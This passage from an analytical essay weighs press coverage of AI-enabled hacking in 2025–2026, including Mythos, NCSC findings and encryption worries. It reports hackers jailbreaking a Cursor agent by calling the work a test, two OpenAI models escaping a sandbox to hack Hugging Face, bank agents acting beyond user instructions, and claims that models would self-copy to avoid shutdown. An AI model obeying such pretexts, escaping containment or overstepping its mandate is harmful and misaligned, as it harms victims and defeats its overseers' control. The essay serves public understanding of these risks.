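The hackers directed the agent fairly closely in this case, telling it to find working passwords or get them an administrator's account. It carried out hundreds of malicious operations after they claimed that it was all a simulation. It did not always succeed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. Satter wrote that it had helped the gang break in, whereas IBTimes UK's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Told Cursor AI It Was a 'Test'* (2026) reports that the hackers turned to it after they already had access. The number of victims also varies. OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* gives ten target organisations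 in Gambit's logs but at least seven confirmed breaches in the Reuters report. Totals can differ even among people who have the actual chats, so Anthropic was right to qualify its count of 17 with "potentially".

Aurora and the Talos files make Anthropic's 2025 reports more believable. In all of them, hackers got past a model's safeguards with little more than a claim to be authorised, and agents did real work during break-ins. The agents' failures in the Talos files and the Aurora case also fit the errors Anthropic admitted in its November report. The evidence also shows that the NCSC's January 2024 forecast was soon out of date. The NCSC had expected AI to give attackers little or no help in moving through a network over the next two years, but attackers in both of Anthropic's cases used AI to do this within that period.

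Evidence for a complete attack run by AI is weaker. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, an attack in which one hacker used agents to write exploit code, steal data and negotiate with the victim. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, told Axios that the bitcoin address may have been hallucinated and that the attack had not encrypted the victim's data in a recoverable way. If he is right, the hacker could not have restored the files and may have had no way to collect a ransom.

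The broadest evidence came from the NCSC, which said on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had described attackers using agents built on software originally meant for authorised security testing. These agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no capabilities that a typical attacker lacked. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

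NCSC still called this "an uplift in capability", which is consistent if uplift includes doing familiar things faster and to more victims. Its finding is especially credible because NCSC drew on reports from many organisations and does not sell an AI model. However, Martin does not say how many attacks there were, so the size of the rise is unknown. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. The two reports are compatible because the attacks NCSC described in late November relied on old weaknesses.

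Heather Adkins told NBC in August 2025 that AI was doing what people already knew how to do. More than a year later, that was still a fair description of most attacks NCSC was seeing, though Google's zero-day case may have been an exception. But on 1 December NCSC warned of "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

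## Did Collier's 2026 reporting overstate or understate the danger?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public because it was so good at hacking. The company said Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon, access to the model so they could fix their software first. Collier covered the decision for NBC News in "The Vulnpocalypse".

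The most detailed outside account of that article is hostile. *America Prepares as Anthropic Mythos is 100X More Deadly*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, describes Collier's experts warning that hackers with AI could crash financial systems, lock up hospitals and shut down water treatment plants. The blogger thought Collier had rehashed the panic of 1983, when the film *WarGames* and a group of teenage hackers from Milwaukee alarmed Congress.

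### Were the experts selling fear?

The blogger mainly objected that every source Collier quoted stood to gain from frightened customers. The sources included Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties, and Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official now at Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware. Others came from the security firms Luta Security and Scythe. But the blogger's list also includes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had called the banks to an emergency meeting and had no security product to sell.

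Four security firms is still a narrow range of sources, and Collier could have added someone who runs a hospital's network or studies attacks at a university. But the narrow range doesn't make the four experts wrong. Many of the people who know most about stopping hackers work for companies that charge for it. The blogger does too, and has spent over a decade showing companies how to break and secure AI. Dismissing the experts for their commercial interest would mean dismissing the blogger as well.

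A more useful test is whether an expert ever says anything that is bad for business, and Kaiser did. In the April NBC article she warned about "wannabes" gaining new powers, but in May she told Reuters that most threats still did not rely on AI. Halcyon can sell ransomware protection whether or not attackers use AI, so the admission did its business little harm, but someone trying to sell fear of AI would have been unlikely to volunteer it. Her statements are compatible because the warning was about who might attack in future, while the Reuters comment described existing threats. Readers of the NBC article needed both, and flyingpenguin's account mentions only the warning.

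Rob Joyce, the former NSA official, was at least as alarmed as Collier's experts. He had been cautious about zero-days in his 2023 forecast, but in Joyce Cyber's *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse* (2026) he wrote that Mythos, given enough computing power, could find a way to exploit essentially everything it was pointed at. He welcomed Glasswing but worried about the rest of the internet, because the programme would harden only a handful of platforms. Joyce now has his own business, but his earlier caution makes it harder to dismiss him as a salesman.

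The blogger also accepted the most important number in the dispute, that Mythos had produced 181 working exploits from a set of vulnerabilities on which Anthropic's previous best model had succeeded twice. flyingpenguin called this "a real capability jump" but also described Mythos as just a much faster fuzzer. That comparison undersells Mythos, because fuzzing stops well short of producing a working exploit.

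Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* quotes Schneier calling the announcement "very much a PR play" and saying that lots of reporters were "breathlessly repeating Anthropic's talking points". The quoted remarks do not single out Collier. As evidence, Schneier cited Aisle, a security company that had replicated similar vulnerabilities with older, cheaper models that anyone could use. He also thought defenders still had the advantage, because AI was better at finding and fixing flaws than at turning them into attacks.

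Schneier's first point undercuts Anthropic's publicity but implies a greater danger. If public models could already find similar flaws, keeping Mythos private protected people less than Anthropic implied. A reporter who accepted the company's account would have exaggerated how special Mythos was and understated how much capability was already available. Schneier wrote that everyone who was panicking was "correct about the problem", though he was unsure whether the big change had just happened or was still some months away.

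By May, practitioners had begun to push back, and Reuters reported that early fears about Mythos were looking overstated, in a story Insurance Journal carried as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Isaac Evans, who runs the software-security firm Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but said that what was known about its use in the field did not justify the response. Someone with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking the bugs, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. The same person conceded that Mythos could find more bugs with less detailed instructions than earlier models, which lowered the barrier to entry.

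A month was too short to settle much. Most of what Reuters heard suggested that the danger had not arrived yet. Running Mythos well took a lot of computing power and a carefully built working environment, but Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected people to solve that problem "pretty quickly".

The flood of vulnerabilities did come. Microsoft's monthly security update fixed a record 570 or so flaws in July, about 620 in August and roughly 972 in September, 112 of them critical, according to Schneier (2026). Google and other companies also published record numbers. These counts don't show how many of the flaws AI found, and they include only flaws that were fixed. But if "Vulnpocalypse" meant more vulnerabilities than defenders could comfortably handle, Collier was right several months before it happened.

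If Collier's article meant that hospitals and waterworks would fail, it looks overstated so far. In November the NCSC was still describing familiar, mostly preventable attacks. Even flyingpenguin thought other coverage had been worse. Matteo Wong of The Atlantic had written that Mythos might be able to take over most of the world's servers.

### What Collier objected to that autumn

Between September and December 2026, Collier posted publicly more often about exaggeration than about danger. That summer, AI models had broken into real companies during tests. In the most serious case, in July, two OpenAI models escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* called the incident unprecedented.

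One of Collier's posts shared a report that AI companies were shutting cybersecurity experts out of their safety plans. This warning was more practical than most that autumn, and other reporting gives it some support. Security professionals interviewed in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) questioned how OpenAI and Anthropic contained their models and complained that no federal regulator or truly independent outsider was checking. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, listed measures the companies could take, such as limiting an agent's permissions and watching for unusual behaviour. Security teams have done both for years, so it would make little sense to leave them out of the planning.

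In October Collier accused Axios of misleading readers about rogue AI in banking. The story was almost certainly Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, headlined "Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts". Slashdot's *Unvetted AI Agents Are Accessing US Bank Accounts* (2026) quotes its opening, which described banks detecting "unauthorized third-party AI agents" inside customers' accounts. The customers had generally let the agents in and given them the login details, according to EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026). The agents were unauthorised only in the sense that the banks had not approved them, though the wording suggests a break-in.

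Collier's complaint was fair about the opening of Axios's story, but less so about the whole. Axios had told its readers how the agents got in, since EconoTimes took the detail about customers from Axios. Axios's sources also said some agents had tried to do things that appeared to go beyond their users' instructions. An agent that moves money without being asked is a problem for a bank, and "rogue" is not an absurd word for it, though such behavior isn't hacking. Critics had made much the same objection to NBC's own headline in August 2025.

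Collier also attacked what he called "AI hype-doomerism", and many security specialists were saying something similar. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne told Johnson that the summer's incidents deserved serious attention, but that people were using cybersecurity "as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". He gave the example of the argument that if AI can hack everything, it will control everything and kill everyone.

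Two exchanges show what the specialists objected to. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, told CBS News that people could not unplug a frontier model once it was deployed, because it would copy itself to thousands of other computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need what are effectively supercomputers, which are found almost only in data centres. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could build a network of hijacked computers (a botnet) able to take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning". Amodei had not explained how the break-ins would work or how the botnet would survive and stay ahead of the police.

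Tait and Martin made the stronger arguments as stated, but Tait's answer covers only the largest models. Schneier had argued in July, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, that smaller open models, especially several working together, were as good as the leading companies' models and would spread from person to person without any safeguards. If he is even roughly right, the danger does not depend on a supercomputer escaping.

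"Hype-doomerism" also groups together people with different motives. Amodei was describing the power of the kind of product his company sells. Coxon had given up a job at that company and, even if wrong about how models copy themselves, had nothing to advertise. The April article and the autumn posts are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the article was mainly about people attacking with AI, while two of the posts were about AI acting on its own or destroying the world. The Hugging Face breach falls between the two, since no hacker directed it, but people could find it alarming without believing in an apocalypse.

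### The encryption scare

Collier's scepticism faced its hardest test in late November, when rumours spread that AI models were close to solving P versus NP. This is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Much of modern encryption depends on problems whose answers are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to find. Collier wrote that there was no public evidence that anyone had broken everyday encryption.

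Public evidence already showed that AI could do serious work in this field. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two results that researchers obtained with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full version has. Neither result affected any system in use.

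On Monday 30 November Anthropic also announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack lattice problems, the mathematics behind some of the encryption standards meant to replace today's. CBS News ran the Associated Press story as *Anthropic says unreleased Claude models found theoretical way to crack internet encryption* (2026). The headline included "theoretical", but "crack internet encryption" could draw attention away from it. Collier correctly reported that the finding was theoretical. Anthropic said it had no practical consequences for current systems, and independent cryptographers agreed that the attack was not practical, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

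Two days later, the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). The agency called for immediately speeding up the move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, and eight technology companies backed the call. But on the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply.

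Anthropic and OpenAI gave a few more details on 5 December, in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They did not affect the post-quantum standards, were not an immediate threat to the public, and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

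So there were two sets of findings, and it was easy to confuse them:

| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Who found them | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What they affect | Two post-quantum algorithms | Some standards in use today |
| What is public | The papers | Only that the weaknesses exist |
| Danger now | None in practice | No immediate threat, according to the companies and the government |

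Collier was right on both points. There was no public evidence of a break, even after the joint statement. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, noted that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the flaws weakened them slightly or cracked them completely. Without those details, people speculated, and some feared that banks were days or weeks from being exposed. Collier helped readers by telling them in late November that nobody had shown any such thing.

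But Collier's statement covered only public evidence. The companies had made their discoveries "in recent months" and reported them promptly, so by late November the government probably already knew. Collier could hardly have reported discoveries he didn't know about, but he could have warned that a lack of public evidence proves little in this field, because anyone who finds a serious flaw in widely used encryption has good reason to keep quiet until people can replace it. Neither his statement nor his report on the lattice finding mentioned that possibility, and a reader of both could easily have concluded that the danger was entirely theoretical.

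The companies' behaviour suggests they took the weaknesses seriously as a practical problem. They had planned to move their systems to post-quantum encryption over several years, but now aimed to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. They also restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. Outsiders still cannot tell how bad the weaknesses are.

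### Can ordinary defences cope?

These arguments reflect a disagreement about whether AI changes what defenders have to do. In September 2026, Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argued in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* that it mostly does not. He pointed out that automated attacks are not new. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of machines it had infected every 8.5 seconds, and an LLM is far slower than a program like that. He also argued that criminals have little reason to build things with AI when other criminals already sell better tools cheaply.

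People still do one part of an attack by hand, moving from the first compromised machine to control of the whole network, and they have been getting faster at it. CrowdStrike found that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to reach another machine or gain higher privileges. But that time had been falling steadily since 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and Hutchins saw little evidence that AI caused the later part of the decline.

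Hutchins also cited a test of Mythos Preview by Britain's AI Security Institute. Mythos took full control of a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and no defenders in three of ten attempts. Hutchins put the cost at $8,000 to $42,000 per success, enough for a criminal to hire several people. The results are less comforting than he suggests, because Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps on average and was still improving when the budget ran out. The price of a given level of ability also tends to fall. In the institute's separate hacking puzzles, Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

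Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks were "still extremely rare" soon needed qualifying, since the NCSC reported a marked rise that had begun the same month. His advice has held up better. He wanted organisations to keep passwords where an intruder cannot read them, give every machine a different administrator password, and stop most machines from communicating with each other. Like Magonia's author, he thought defenders could then catch even an attacker with a zero-day. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security was one of the four firms on flyingpenguin's list, gave partly similar advice. She called the threat "bigger and faster" but said the fundamentals still held. She also told defenders to match AI with AI, which Hutchins considers a distraction, and her article notes that her company specialises in this work.

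The Hugging Face breach is the best evidence against complacency because it hit a real company's production systems, not an undefended copy. Hugging Face fought the models off, but it had to use an open Chinese model because the safety filters on American ones interfered. This counts against Hutchins's view that defenders do not need AI. But the breach also supports Hartman, because OpenAI had first failed to contain its own models, and it later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

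The day after OpenAI made that admission, it joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies in an open letter warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) put the time left at months. The letter named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets, as Collier's experts had in April. Many of the signatories sell AI, security or both, so flyingpenguin's complaint also applies to them. Their deadline is a forecast, and nobody has published the evidence needed to check it.

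The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. Hutchins thinks basic precautions would stop most attackers, but says many organisations buy an alarm system instead. Security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that summer about models that could hack on their own, then recommended the usual precautions with more urgency. The companies' letter gave organisations months to take the same precautions that, as Schneier pointed out, people had discussed at a US Senate hearing in 1998.
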